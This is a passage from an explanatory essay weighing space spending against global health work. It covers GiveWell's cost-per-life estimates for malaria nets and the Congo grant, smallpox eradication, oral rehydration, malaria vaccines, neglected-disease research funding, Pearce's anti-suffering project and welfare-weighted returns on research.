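| Resistance weakens nets by 45% instead of 11% | $8,100 |
| Malaria kills half as many children | $10,000 |
| Both of the last two | $16,100 |

The 45 percent is GiveWell's estimate for ordinary nets in Uganda, but the campaign there planned to use nets with an added chemical that restores most of the lost effect. Ordinary nets are cheaper, so $8,100 somewhat overstates what they would cost per death prevented.

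Halving the malaria death rate doubles the cost of saving a life with nets, because the same number of nets prevents half as many deaths. If the malaria vaccines now reaching African clinics work well, that cost will rise because fewer children will be dying of malaria. The cost also depends heavily on location, since death rates differ between countries. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) puts the yearly malaria death rate among young children at 0.25 percent in Zambia, 0.47 percent in Chad and 0.88 percent in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

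### The $276 million grant for Congo

In the Congo, about one child in 12 dies before the age of five, and malaria contributes to more than half of those deaths. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving (2026), a large American funder, announced that it and GiveWell would give the Against Malaria Foundation $276 million for mosquito nets there, the largest grant either had ever made. The money should buy 92 million nets for campaigns between 2027 and 2029 and prevent about 67,000 deaths, mostly among young children. That is roughly $4,100 per death prevented.

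Dividing $276 million by 92 million nets gives $3 each, half the usual price of $6, because the Global Fund will pay for most of the delivery. Without the grant, the Fund would have spent about $115 million on both buying and delivering nets. With the grant, it can spend that money on delivery alone. GiveWell therefore credits the grant with only the 46 million nets that families would not otherwise have received, at about $6 each, and with preventing one death for every 690 of those additional nets.

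The two funders disagree about what would have happened without them. Coefficient Giving says that 10 of the country's 26 provinces would have had no funding for a campaign, while GiveWell says about 16 would have gone without one. GiveWell's number matches the charity's planning, in which the other available money would have protected 55 million people and left out 74 million in 16 provinces. Coefficient Giving may have mistakenly given the number of provinces that would have had nets.

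Of the money, $54 million is for a second round of nets in five of the worst-affected provinces, if the national malaria programme and its partners agree. Nets wear out quickly in the Congo. The share of infants sleeping under one falls from more than 80 percent in the months after a campaign to about half after two years and roughly 20 percent after three, according to GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*.

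Before making the grant, its researchers also looked for signs that earlier campaigns had worked. Provinces had distributed nets at different times, so the researchers could use a national survey from 2023 and 2024 to compare children born in the year after a campaign with those born just before it. Mortality was 16 percent lower among those born afterwards, close to the reduction of at most 14 percent implied by the cost estimates.

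The result is less certain than GiveWell's description of a significant reduction suggests. *Footnotes for "Our Largest Grant To Date"* gives an uncertainty range from a fall of 2.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.3, so the comparison alone can't rule out zero effect. A joint test of all the groups born after campaigns gave stronger evidence. An outside researcher has repeated the analysis, and GiveWell was still reviewing the results when it announced the grant.

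### Other programmes, and Gates's $1,000

Nets are not the cheapest way to save a life among the four programmes that GiveWell recommends most strongly:

| Programme | Cost of reaching one person | Average cost per life saved, 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $2 per child per year | $3,500 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | $7 per child | $4,000 |
| Cash for parents who have infants vaccinated | $146 per infant | $4,500 |
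| Malaria nets | $6 per net | $5,500 |

Vitamin A helps children resist infection, and the malaria medicine protects them during the four months of the year when the disease spreads fastest. The vaccination programme, in northern Nigeria, has a high cost per child but prevents about one death for every 31 infants. The order of the four programmes is not very reliable. GiveWell rates the evidence for vitamin A slightly lower than for the others because results vary between studies, and a difference of $1,000 is small compared with the changes in the Uganda example.

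*Bill Gates would rather invest in vaccines than go to Mars* (Taylor, 2023) quotes a BBC interview in which Gates said that measles vaccines save lives for "$1,000 per life saved". That is less than a third of the lowest figure in the table. The quoted remarks don't include a source, but we can work out what would have to be true for the figure to be correct.

The cost per life saved is the cost of vaccinating a child divided by the chance that the vaccine saves that child's life. If a vaccination costs $20, it must save one child in 50 for the cost per life to be $1,000. This is believable where measles is spreading and few children are immune. But if a campaign spends $5 a dose on 100 children and 80 of them are already immune, it spends $500 to protect 20 children, or $25 each, and that doesn't account for how likely those 20 were to catch measles. Where most people are vaccinated, outbreaks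 are rarer and an unprotected child is less likely to be exposed to the virus. The children still unvaccinated may also live furthest from a clinic, which makes them expensive to reach.

So $1,000 could be a fair average for past measles campaigns and still be far too low for the next one. GiveWell (2021) illustrates the difference with a hypothetical plan for the Against Malaria Foundation to distribute nets in Nigeria. The first $1 million goes where malaria is worst and saves 200 lives, at $5,000 each. The next $2 million goes to places with less malaria and saves 250 lives, at $8,000 each. The average is about $6,700, but a donor who gives after the first $1 million pays $8,000 per life. Actual grants can differ more. In March 2020, GiveWell funded the same malaria medicine in Burkina Faso at an estimated $2,000 per life and in Chad at $8,000.

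Vaccines can still be very cost-effective where coverage is low. GiveWell's *Looking Ahead to the Next Generation of Malaria Tools* describes its vaccination work in Congolese provinces where only about half of children get the vaccines they need, and about one unvaccinated child in 13 dies of a vaccine-preventable disease. That death rate covers all the diseases that routine vaccines prevent, so measles accounts for only part of it.

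Very low figures can also come from simple omissions. GiveWell (2017) reprints a discussion of an old estimate that nets save a life for $200. The estimate combined the cost of delivering a net with the number of lives saved by nets in use, as though families used every net they received.

### Doubts about the estimates

*Concerns about AMF from GiveWell reading*, by an outside reader of this research, argues that the true cost of saving a life with nets could be $20,000 or more. That is plausible, since two pieces of bad news were enough to raise the cost to $16,100 in the Uganda example. The true cost could also be lower than estimated. GiveWell puts the malaria death rate in Uganda at 0.3 to 0.9 percent, and changing that rate alone moves the cost from about $10,600 at the low end to $3,500 at the high end. The range reflects the judgement of GiveWell's staff and covers only the middle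 half of what they consider possible, so they see an even chance that the true rate lies outside it.

The death rate is the input most open to doubt. The 20 countries with the highest child death rates had 44 percent of the deaths in 2024 but supplied only 11 percent of the data behind the UN's estimates, according to UNICEF. When GiveWell used other sources alongside the Global Burden of Disease for its 2024 grant, its estimate for Chad rose by 72 percent. GiveWell assumes that malaria contributes to 56 percent of young children's deaths in both the Congo and Sierra Leone. But researchers who examined tissue from 294 children who had died in Sierra Leone found that malaria had played a part in 43 percent of the deaths. If 43 percent were also right for the Congo, the grant would cost about $5,400 per life saved instead of $4,100, which would hardly be a reason to cancel it.

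Checking the results of finished campaigns would help more than refining the forecasts. GiveWell admitted in its account of the 2024 grant that it had not followed up most of its earlier net grants in any depth. It has since begun to publish reviews that compare its predictions with the results, including one of past grants in the Congo (GiveWell, *Podcast Episode 29*).

Another weakness is that the trials are old. Researchers ran them between 1985 and 2002, when fewer mosquitoes were resistant to insecticide, and most of the trials that compared treated nets with no nets lasted two years or less. In most of those, staff dipped the nets in fresh insecticide every six months, and some visited homes to check that families were using them properly. Campaigns today do much less of this, but modern nets hold their insecticide for longer, and some contain chemicals that work against resistant mosquitoes.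 The original trials are unlikely to be repeated, because it would be hard to justify leaving a control group without nets now that doctors know they work. The best substitute is a comparison like the one in the Congo survey, which roughly agreed with the old trials.

Critics of aid also worry that donations let governments and other funders spend less. This is roughly the reverse of Stuhlinger's doubt that Congress would move money taken from one budget into another. The risk is greatest for the Congo grant, which will cover about two-thirds of the cost of the country's net campaigns. GiveWell says it doesn't know how other funders will respond to a donation that large. The Global Fund considers expected money from other donors when it divides its budget between countries, so it could give the Congo less next time.

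But displaced money usually goes to something else, and some of it saves lives there. An older GiveWell spreadsheet estimates that saving a life through additional government health spending on young children costs $12,254. Suppose a donor gives $1 million for nets, and the government responds by moving $1 million to other health care for young children. The donation then adds no nets, but the government's money saves about 80 lives in its new use, less than half of the 200 in the Uganda example. If the government spent the money on a palace instead, the donation would save nobody. For Uganda, GiveWell's range for this allowance is 14 to 58 percent, which gives a cost per life between $3,900 and $8,100.

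The remaining objection is that a count of deaths leaves out other suffering. A child who has malaria three times and recovers has suffered a good deal, and so have the parents, but none of that affects the $5,500 figure. Someone who wants to reduce suffering might prefer a programme that saves fewer lives but prevents more pain. The Happier Lives Institute, which judges charities by their effect on people's wellbeing, counts the effect of nets on quality of life as well as the lives they save.

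GiveWell tries to include some of these benefits in a separate score, which it uses to choose between programmes. One unit of this score is the value of doubling a person's spending for a year. Preventing the death of a child under five from malaria counts as 116 units, and preventing an older person's death counts as 73. Children who escape malaria also seem to earn more as adults, and these higher earnings make up 32 percent of the benefits GiveWell calculates for Uganda. The evidence comes from studies of campaigns that wiped out malaria in parts of the Americas and India decades ago, and GiveWell has so little confidence in it that it discounts the effect by 70 percent. The cost per life saved does not depend on future earnings.

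No study can prove that a child's life is worth 116 doublings of somebody's spending. Public health economists and many parents would choose different weights. GiveWell publishes its calculations in a spreadsheet that anyone can copy and use with their own weights.

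## Research aimed directly at disease and pain

Every programme GiveWell recommends distributes something that researchers first had to develop, such as long-lasting insecticide for bed nets. A scientist who cares about suffering can therefore help develop new products instead of distributing existing ones. Such research can be as ambitious as a Moon landing, and it competes for money with both rockets and bed nets. Stuhlinger's story of the count and the lens-grinder seems a better argument for medical research than for a flight to Mars, if its history is accurate.

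### The microscope and the plague

Stuhlinger wrote that the world got rid of plague in most places largely because of studies the microscope made possible. A columnist in The New Daily (2021) suspects Stuhlinger of favouring his native Germany in his account of the microscope's origin, since Dutch lens makers and Galileo usually get the credit. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, who described bacteria in 1676, also worked without a count's support. He sold cloth in Delft, held a paid post with the town and made lenses in his spare time.

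In 1656 Athanasius Kircher, a German Jesuit in Rome, examined the blood of plague victims under a microscope, reported seeing tiny worms and concluded that living things spread the disease. He was right that living things spread it, but his microscope was too weak to show plague bacteria and he had probably seen blood cells. Alexandre Yersin identified the bacterium in Hong Kong in 1894, about three centuries after the first microscopes. By then, Western Europe had been almost free of plague for more than 150 years, since an outbreak that began in Marseille in 1720. Historians still argue about why it receded. Quarantine for ships and a guarded frontier with the Ottoman Empire, neither of which depended on microscopes, probably helped.

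| Advance | Date | Did it need the microscope? |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine against plague | from 1377 | No |
| Smallpox vaccine | 1796 | No |
| London's main sewers, which ended its cholera epidemics | 1860s | No |
| Antitoxin for diphtheria | 1890s | Yes, to identify the bacterium |
| Proof that mosquitoes carry malaria | 1897 | Yes, to find the parasite in the insect |
| Antibiotics that cure plague | 1940s | Yes, through the study of bacteria |

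Stuhlinger was wrong about how plague disappeared from Europe, but he was right about much of later medicine. Untreated bubonic plague kills between 30 and 60 percent of the people who catch it, and antibiotics save most patients who get them promptly. But the townspeople who complained about the count would have had to wait about 300 years for that cure.

The story may not support a general rule, because reasoning backwards from a success like the microscope leaves out the projects that failed. Rich patrons around 1600 paid for many curious projects. The emperor Rudolf II, in Prague, supported the astronomer Johannes Kepler, but he also supported many alchemists, who never made gold.

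How productive undirected research looks depends on whether a study starts from medical successes or from basic science. In 1976 Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps traced the leading advances in heart and lung medicine back to 529 key papers, and found that 41 percent of them reported work with no clinical aim. This is the usual evidence for Stuhlinger's view. In 2003 Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues instead followed 101 papers from leading basic science journals of 1979 to 1983 that had promised a medical use. About twenty years later, five of the discoveries had led to a licensed treatment, and doctors were using one of those treatments widely. Undirected research is behind much of medicine, but most individual projects don't lead to a treatment, even when the researchers are already studying biology and expect a medical use.

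### Smallpox

The World Health Organization (WHO) began its intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967, when the disease was infecting 10 to 15 million people a year and killing perhaps 2 million. The last person to catch it naturally, a hospital cook in Somalia named Ali Maow Maalin, fell ill in October 1977 and recovered. The campaign cost about $300 million, and the affected countries paid about two-thirds of it. NASA's spending fell by more than that, $470 million, in a single year in the late 1960s. Eradication also let countries stop protecting themselves against smallpox, which had cost the United States alone about $150 million a year.

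Edward Jenner had supplied the vaccine in 1796, but the campaign still needed research on how to use it in hot, poor countries. In the early 1950s Leslie Collier in London worked out how to freeze-dry the vaccine in quantity so that it could last for weeks without a refrigerator. Benjamin Rubin, at the American drug company Wyeth, designed a needle with two prongs that held a tiny drop of vaccine between them. With this needle, each batch could vaccinate about four times as many people, and a villager could learn to use it in minutes.

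The other important advance was a change of tactics. In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, had too little vaccine for everyone. He asked missionaries with radios to report new cases and vaccinated the people around each one. This stopped the outbreak even though most of the population had no protection. The campaign adopted his method elsewhere.

Smallpox was an unusually good target for eradication because it had no animal host, survivors were immune for life, and the rash made cases easy to find. The WHO had launched a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955 and spent far more on it than on smallpox, but gave up the goal in 1969 as mosquitoes became resistant to DDT and parasites to the main drug. It did clear malaria from parts of Europe and the Americas. Still, citing smallpox as the typical return on a directed programme means selecting a success, much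 as Stuhlinger did.

The Cold War helped the effort to eradicate smallpox. The Soviet Union proposed eradication in 1958 and gave more than a billion doses of vaccine while it was racing the United States to the Moon.

### Salt, sugar and water

Cholera and other severe diarrhoeas kill mainly by draining the body of water and salt. Doctors could replace both through a vein, but that took sterile fluid and trained staff, and epidemics tend to strike where both are scarce. Drinking salt water doesn't work, because the sick gut doesn't absorb it.

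In 1960 the biochemist Robert Crane proposed that the cells lining the gut take in sodium and glucose together, and water follows. Cholera leaves this mechanism working, so a patient who drinks water containing the right mixture of sugar and salt can absorb it. Crane was not looking for a cholera treatment, so his work is a fair example of basic research leading to one, although he was already studying the organ that cholera affects.

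Turning the idea into a treatment took about eight years. In an early trial in the Philippines, the mixture was wrong and several patients died. In 1968 David Nalin and Richard Cash, two young Americans at a cholera laboratory in Dhaka, reported that patients who drank as much fluid as they were losing needed about 80 percent less intravenous fluid. Three years later, cholera broke out among refugees from the war in what became Bangladesh. Dilip Mahalanabis, a doctor in a camp that was running out of intravenous fluid, had his staff mix salt, baking soda and glucose in drums and let relatives give it to the sick. Fewer than 4 percent of his patients died, down from 20 to 30 percent before. The difference is too large to be due to chance, although this was not a controlled trial.

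Nobody has an agreed figure for what the research on oral rehydration cost. A packet of the salts costs about ten cents. During the 1980s the Bangladeshi charity BRAC sent women to about 12 million households to teach mothers to make the drink from a pinch of salt and a handful of raw sugar. Common estimates are that the treatment has saved more than 50 million lives worldwide, but they are rough because they depend on guesses about how many children would have died without it.

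More than fifty years after Nalin and Cash's trial, fewer than half of the world's children with diarrhoea get oral rehydration treatment. More research on the mixture would do little for the rest, who need somebody to hand them a packet. This fits Richard Nelson's point that some problems are hard to solve with cleverness.

### Two malaria vaccines after forty years

The malaria parasite is a much harder target than smallpox. It has thousands of genes and changes form several times inside the body, and people who survive malaria can catch it again. In 1984 American researchers sequenced the gene for a protein that coats the parasite when a mosquito injects it. The company now called GSK, working with the US Army, attached part of this protein to a protein from the hepatitis B virus, which clumps into particles that the immune system recognizes. By 1987 they had created the vaccine RTS,S.

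Its main trial ran from 2009 to 2014 with about 15,500 children in seven African countries. The WHO then asked for a pilot programme, because vaccinated children in the trial had more meningitis than the others. The pilot began in 2019 in randomly chosen areas of Ghana, Kenya and Malawi, and found no link between the vaccine and meningitis. Deaths from all causes except injury fell by 13 percent among children of the eligible age. The WHO recommended the vaccine in 2021. Development had cost GSK roughly $700 million and the Gates Foundation more than $200 million.

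The University of Oxford developed R21, and the Serum Institute of India makes it. The vaccine uses the same malaria protein, packed more densely on each particle.

| | RTS,S | R21 |
|---|---|---|
| Children in the main trial | about 15,500 | about 4,800 |
| Reduction in malaria cases in the first year | 56% | 75% where malaria is seasonal, 68% elsewhere |
| Longer result | 36% over four years, with a fourth dose | not yet known when the WHO recommended it |
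| WHO recommendation | 2021 | 2023 |
| Price per dose | about $10, to fall below $5 by 2028 | about $4, to fall to $2.99 under a 2025 agreement |

Efficacy means the proportion of cases prevented. If 100 unvaccinated children had 100 bouts of malaria in a year, 100 children given a 75 percent effective vaccine would have 25. The table doesn't prove that R21 works better, because the trials took place in different years and places, and at the seasonal sites the R21 team gave the doses just before the rains. No large trial has compared the two vaccines directly. R21 is cheaper. The four doses a child needs cost about $16, and will cost about $12 at the lower price.

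R21 was also quicker to develop. It took a little over ten years, partly because researchers already knew from RTS,S which protein to use. Cameroon began the first routine malaria vaccination in January 2024, forty years after researchers sequenced the gene for that protein. By the end of 2025, 24 African countries were vaccinating children with one of the two vaccines.

### Patients who cannot pay

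Sleeping sickness, which tsetse flies spread and which is almost always fatal without treatment, had neither malaria's large number of patients nor its rich backer. In the late 1990s doctors were still treating it with an arsenic compound that killed roughly one patient in 20. One man recalled that the injection "felt like fire". Anderson (2026), in *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers*, recounts that a safer drug existed, but its maker had stopped producing it in 1995 because it made no profit. Production resumed in 2001, after a campaign by Médecins Sans Frontières and the discovery that the same chemical, in a cream, slows the growth of facial hair.

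In June 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo registered acoziborole, which cures sleeping sickness with a single dose of tablets. The drug company Sanofi developed it with the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative. The initiative is one of about a dozen non-profit partnerships that date from around 2000 and work on medicines with no commercial market.

Companies have little financial reason to develop drugs for people who can't pay much. If a million people need a drug and can pay $5 each, the most a company can earn is $5 million, which would not cover one large trial. A baldness cure might earn back the cost of the same trial in a week. Governments can offer rewards, and Patton (2025), in *The new reality of R&D funding for neglected tropical diseases*, counts incentives for drug companies among the newer hopes. Under American law, a company that wins approval for a drug for one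 of these diseases gets a voucher for faster review of another drug, and it can sell the voucher. But the voucher depends on approval, so a company can collect it without ever selling the drug cheaply.

Public research leans the same way. In *Attention to Local Health Burden and the Global Disparity of Health Research* (2014), James Evans, Jae-Mahn Shim and John Ioannidis compared the number of medical papers on 111 conditions with the harm each one does. They measured harm in disability-adjusted life years:

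burden = years of life lost to early death + (years lived with the condition × its severity)

Severity runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Evans and colleagues found that conditions with a greater global burden tended to attract slightly fewer papers. Within each country, clinical trials followed the local burden quite closely. But rich countries publish most of the research, so the world's total follows the disease burden in those countries.

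Counting papers is a crude test, because reducing the harm from diarrhoea may depend more on supplying rehydration salts than on publishing research. The study does explain how the neglect can arise without anyone intending it, for example when Danish researchers reasonably choose to study Danish patients.

Worldwide spending on research into neglected diseases was $4.17 billion in 2023, nearly $650 million below its 2018 peak, according to Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025). PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa* (2026) reports that it fell by almost $97 million more in 2024, the third annual fall in a row. The remaining total of a little over $4 billion, about a sixth of NASA's budget, covers malaria, tuberculosis, HIV in poor countries and many rarer infections. TB Alliance's *Funding for TB and Neglected Disease Research Must Increase* (2025) reports that tuberculosis research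 received $806 million in 2023, when governments had just set a target of $5 billion a year.

The money comes from few sources. According to Impact Global Health, governments supplied 63 percent of it in 2023, the lowest share on record, and the Gates Foundation gave 83 percent of the philanthropic part. The foundation cut its grants to the non-profit partnerships by nearly a quarter in 2024, and no other donor was close to its size. The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative spent 23 percent less on research in 2025. Anderson reports that a German research official, speaking in Berlin in October 2026, called the partnerships "an amazingly good deal" but warned them that funders could not promise to keep them going.

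Rich countries also spend most of their global health research money at home. According to Devex, about 90 percent of the $71 billion they spent between 2007 and 2023 went to their own institutions. Domestic spending helps protect NASA's budget, since the agency pays people in every state, but it evidently hasn't protected disease research enough.

Advocates say that each dollar of this research returns $405 in benefits to society. PATH quotes the figure alongside an estimate of 40.7 million lives saved between 2000 and 2040. Some of the benefit is therefore a forecast, since 14 years of that period remain. The figure is also an average that includes the great successes, so the next dollar may return less. Even a tenth of that return would be excellent. The field could also take on more people quickly, because many trained biomedical scientists already apply for grants and fail to get them.

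### Pearce's proposal to abolish suffering

The British philosopher David Pearce wants research to go much further than infections. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, which he put online in 1995, he proposed using biotechnology to end suffering in every creature that can feel. He restated the idea in a thirtieth-anniversary interview in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce and Joy, 2025).

Pearce is a negative utilitarian, who judges actions by how much suffering they prevent. In his version, happiness matters only as a tiebreaker between outcomes with equal suffering. He would choose a village where everyone is merely content over a city of joyful people that depends on the torment of one child, however large and joyful the city became. On this view, a bed net that saves a child's life is valuable only for the suffering it spares the child and others.

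Pearce himself raises an awkward consequence of the premise. If only suffering matters, painlessly ending all life would be better than letting it go on. He does think that non-existence would have been better than life as evolution made it. But he disclaims any wish to destroy the world, and worries that the subject distracts from the project, which he notes people can support for other reasons. Someone who thinks happiness matters just as much as suffering, for example, could still want to get rid of chronic pain and depression.

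He proposes replacing pain with what he calls "information-sensitive gradients of bliss". People would still feel better or worse as things went well or badly, but even their worst feelings would be pleasant. Parents would choose genes that raise their children's usual mood. Later generations would do the same for wild animals using gene drives, which are edited genes that spread through a population faster than ordinary inheritance allows.

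His best evidence is Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher who feels very little pain or anxiety and told an interviewer that childbirth was "quite enjoyable, really". She lacks a stretch of DNA in the gene FAAH-OUT. The neighbouring gene, FAAH, makes an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance that acts somewhat like cannabis. Cameron makes less of the enzyme and has more anandamide. Liljenberg's interview with Pearce, *The Painless Future* (2024), mentions a second gene, SCN9A, as a cause of the same condition, but it works differently. Pain nerves need its product to fire. People with no working copy feel no physical pain, but they can be as anxious or sad as anyone else.

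### Objections to the project

Pain warns people of injury. Children who feel none bite their tongues, walk on broken bones and sometimes die young. Researchers who studied the gene SCN9A in Pakistan first heard of a boy who put knives through his arms for street audiences and died after jumping off a roof. Cameron has done far better, but she has burned herself without noticing, and doctors found that one of her hips had badly worn away before it troubled her. Pearce told Liljenberg that an implant could pull a hand off a hot stove automatically, but nobody has built one that protects a whole body. He also suggested, more modestly, raising the pain threshold so that pain is an annoyance but still a signal. This better answers the objection that people need pain as a warning, though it means giving up the claim that nothing needs to hurt.

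Pearce (2019), in *The Imperative To Abolish Suffering*, answers the objection that embryos can't consent to gene editing by arguing that all children are already "untested genetic experiments", since no child agrees to inherit a tendency to depression. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that natural inheritance is automatically fair, but it doesn't show that the risks are equal. Ordinary reproduction shuffles gene variants that people have mostly lived with for a long time, while an edit might combine them in a way nobody has lived with, and the child's descendants would inherit any mistake. Pearce accepts the label "liberal eugenics", meaning that parents would choose freely. Yet he also says that suffering will persist unless all prospective parents edit their children's genes, and it is hard to see how free choice would lead all of them to do so.

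The most serious difficulty is getting from known genetics to the goal. Drug companies saw FAAH as a promising target years before Cameron's case became known. Pfizer tested a pill that blocked the enzyme and raised anandamide as intended, but it relieved arthritis pain no better than a placebo. In 2016 a different FAAH blocker killed a volunteer in a French trial and put others in hospital, probably because it also acted on other enzymes. Drugs aimed at the channel that SCN9A encodes have mostly disappointed too. Work on a related channel in pain nerves led to suzetrigine, a non-opioid painkiller that American regulators approved in January 2025 for short-term pain. But in an earlier-stage trial for sciatica, patients on a placebo improved about as much as those on the drug.

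Mood is even more complicated. Geneticists have linked about 700 variants to depression, most of which change the risk very slightly, so there is no single variant to target. Cameron is one person, and something else about her may contribute to her cheerfulness. Pearce and Joy record his own view that routine gene therapy for mood is "decades away at best", and that suffering will last at least several more centuries. A funder who shares all his values might still choose better painkillers now. Millions of people in poor countries die without morphine, which costs pennies.

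### Whether Pearce would put this before space

The project is tiny. *Suffering Abolitionism* (2024), a chapter from the group Systemic Actions for the Alleviation of Suffering, lists several small organisations that share Pearce's aim. One, a company called The Far Out Initiative, hopes to breed livestock with Cameron's mutations. In 2023 Pearce announced a $1 million gift to the cause, which the group called a "game-changer", though NASA spends that much in about 22 minutes.

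Pearce advises young supporters to consider medical science, bioethics, activism, or an ordinary career from which they can donate, but he doesn't tell them to avoid aerospace. He has said he would love to see a headline in which Elon Musk calls for using biotechnology to abolish suffering. He wants Musk's fame and money for the project but doesn't ask him to give up rockets. He comes closest to ranking the two in his remark to Joy that exploring new states of consciousness would be "a vastly more illuminating prospect than spacefaring", though he was comparing what people might learn once suffering had ended, not where scientists should work today.

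An essay in Salon (2024) uses people's treatment of animals to argue that space colonisation diverts attention and resources, and Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that settling space would increase total suffering. Neither work states Pearce's position. In 2019 he imagined an alien civilisation that had abolished its own suffering and then stopped exploring, and so never found the animals in pain on Earth. He thinks life elsewhere is probably very rare. If it exists, he wants someone to go and help, though in HedWeb's *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2025) he calls rescue missions with human crews "almost certainly infeasible" and leaves the job to machines.

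## Comparing the two per dollar and dividing a budget

Spending NASA's budget on global health would probably save far fewer lives than a critic of space spending might calculate from the cost of preventing malaria deaths. At roughly $5,000 per life saved, the $24.4 billion budget would save nearly 4.9 million lives a year. About that many children under five died from all causes in 2024, but malaria accounted for fewer than a tenth of those deaths, and mosquito nets do little to prevent deaths from other causes, such as premature birth.

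Using an average price for a very large purchase is a mistake. At $6 each, $24.4 billion would buy about four billion nets a year, or between two and three for every person in Africa. The charity would be giving nets to people who already had them long before it had spent all the money.

### Room for more funding

A programme's room for more funding is how much more money it can use before its results per dollar fall sharply. Giving What We Can's *Finishing the fight against malaria*, a fundraising page that uses the $5,000 figure, gives an idea of the amounts for two leading malaria charities and for the disease as a whole:

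| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation's shortfall, July 2026 | about $200 million |
| Extra that Malaria Consortium could use for seasonal medicine | $100–200 million a year |
| All grants that GiveWell directed in 2025 | $427 million |
| Gap between malaria spending in 2024 and the target for 2025 | $5.4 billion |
| NASA's budget in 2026 | $24.4 billion |

NASA's budget is 57 times the $427 million that GiveWell directed. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, the year's grants should save about 86,000 lives. Dividing $427 million by 86,000 gives almost exactly $5,000 per life. The closeness to $5,000 is partly coincidence, because the 86,000 covers only grants whose main aim was to prevent deaths, while the $427 million also paid for iron supplements, research and much else.

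GiveWell expects its grants to approach or pass $1 billion in 2026. Growing that fast is hard even when the money is available. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) predicted that practical limits would probably stop GiveWell from spending everything it received from Coefficient Giving that year.

Health programmes could use at least part of NASA's budget. A government could give the money to the Global Fund or to health ministries, which already spend billions. Some of the capacity to use it existed very recently, in programmes that American aid funded until 2025 and that have since closed. The 25 grants GiveWell made in response to the aid cuts came to only $53 million.

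Suppose Congress moved $1 billion, about 4 percent of NASA's budget, to bed nets, and the cost of saving a life doubled to $10,000 because the best places already had nets. The money would still save 100,000 people. We need a way to compare lives, incomes and research to judge whether NASA would have achieved more with the money.

### What a dollar is worth to different people

Economists often assume that a person's welfare rises with the logarithm of their income:

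welfare = k + m × log(income)

The constants k and m don't affect the comparisons below. Under this assumption, a 10 percent rise in income does a person the same amount of good whatever they earned before, so the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income. An extra dollar is a 0.1 percent rise for someone on $1,000 a year and a 0.002 percent rise for someone on $50,000. A dollar of growth that goes to the second person therefore does a fiftieth as much good as a dollar given to the first.

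The assumption is convenient and roughly fits surveys in which people rate their own lives, but nobody has proved it. Davidson (2022) uses it in *Social Returns to Productivity Growth* to compare very different grants on one scale. Giving a dollar to someone earning $50,000 scores 1, while giving it to someone earning $1,000 scores 50 and to someone earning $500 scores 100.

### What a dollar of research is worth

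The returns of 140 to 210 percent that Fieldhouse and Mertens found for civilian research measure the yearly output from a dollar of research capital, which is the stock of past research still in use. They don't mean that a dollar spent once earns that much every year forever. Dividing the gain in output by the size of the civilian stock gave roughly $1.50 a year for each dollar. Fieldhouse and Mertens do the division for all government research, including military, and get $1.85 (0.11 divided by about 0.06).

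These are gross returns. Research capital loses about 16 percent of its value each year as knowledge goes out of date, so somebody has to keep paying to maintain it. If nobody does, a dollar that yields $1.71 in its first year, their preferred estimate, yields 84 percent of that in the second year, and so on. They also discount later benefits by 7 percent a year. Adding up all the years gives:

1.71 ÷ (0.07 + 0.16) = $7.43

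That is an excellent return, but most of it may go to Americans. If the average American lives on $50,000 a year and everyone's income rises by the same percentage, a dollar of research scores about 7 on Davidson's scale. Giving the dollar to someone who lives on $1,000 a year scores 50.

The comparison changes if the research also helps people elsewhere, which Fieldhouse and Mertens left for others to study. About 23 times as many people live outside the United States as in it, and with logarithmic welfare a 1 percent rise counts the same for a farmer in Malawi as for a dentist in Ohio. Even weak spillovers therefore matter a great deal:

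| Assumption | Score of a dollar of research |
|---|---|
| All benefits stay in the United States | 7 |
| The same, but benefits arrive ten years later | 4 |
| The same, but research loses 8% of its value a year, not 16% | 11 |
| Incomes elsewhere rise by a tenth as much, in percentage terms | 25 |
| Incomes elsewhere rise by a quarter as much | 50 |
| Incomes elsewhere rise by 70% as much | 127 |

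Funding research does more good per dollar than giving cash to someone living on $1,000 only if other countries get more than about a quarter of the percentage gain. The 70 percent figure is Davidson's assumption about how far technical progress in rich countries eventually spreads, and he calls it arbitrary. Phones and solar panels spread almost everywhere, but a maize variety bred for Iowa may be useless in Niger.

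How much a delay reduces the value of a benefit depends on the discount rate. At 7 percent a year, a ten-year wait halves it. The wait could well be that long, since Fieldhouse and Mertens find the clearest gains after 8 to 15 years, and *The Social Returns to Public R&D* expects the gains from a recent American research law to take seven years or more. Davidson thinks helping someone in 500 years is as valuable as helping someone now, so he discounts by only 0.2 percent a year, to allow for the chance of a disaster that wipes out the benefits. At that rate, even a 50-year wait reduces the value by only about a tenth.

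In his main calculation, he assumes that the world's research spending, about $2 trillion a year, raises productivity by 1 percent a year. An extra $20 billion, a hundredth of that spending, should then raise everyone's income by 0.01 percent. Over 50 years and 8 billion people, that does as much good as raising 400 million people's incomes by 10 percent for one year. Giving $50 each to 400 million people who live on $500 a year would also cost $20 billion and raise their incomes by 10 percent, so in this version research and cash do equal good.

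Davidson then makes the calculation more realistic. He credits research with 40 percent of productivity growth, since business methods and practice on the job matter too, and multiplies by 0.7 because the benefits of research spread imperfectly. He also multiplies by 1.5 because more productive firms buy more machines. Counting benefits beyond 50 years raises the estimate, but this is roughly canceled out by ideas getting harder to find, with each doubling of productivity making the next idea about five times harder. After these changes, the $20 billion is equivalent to raising 180 million people's incomes by 10 percent. Research scores 45, less than half as much as cash for someone on $500.

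Davidson says in a shorter summary, *Report on Social Returns to Productivity Growth*, that the result could easily be two or three times too high or too low. The economist Matt Clancy uses a value of $70 per dollar of science in the 80,000 Hours interview *Matt Clancy on whether science is good*. If he means dollars to people in rich countries, that is well within Davidson's margin of error.

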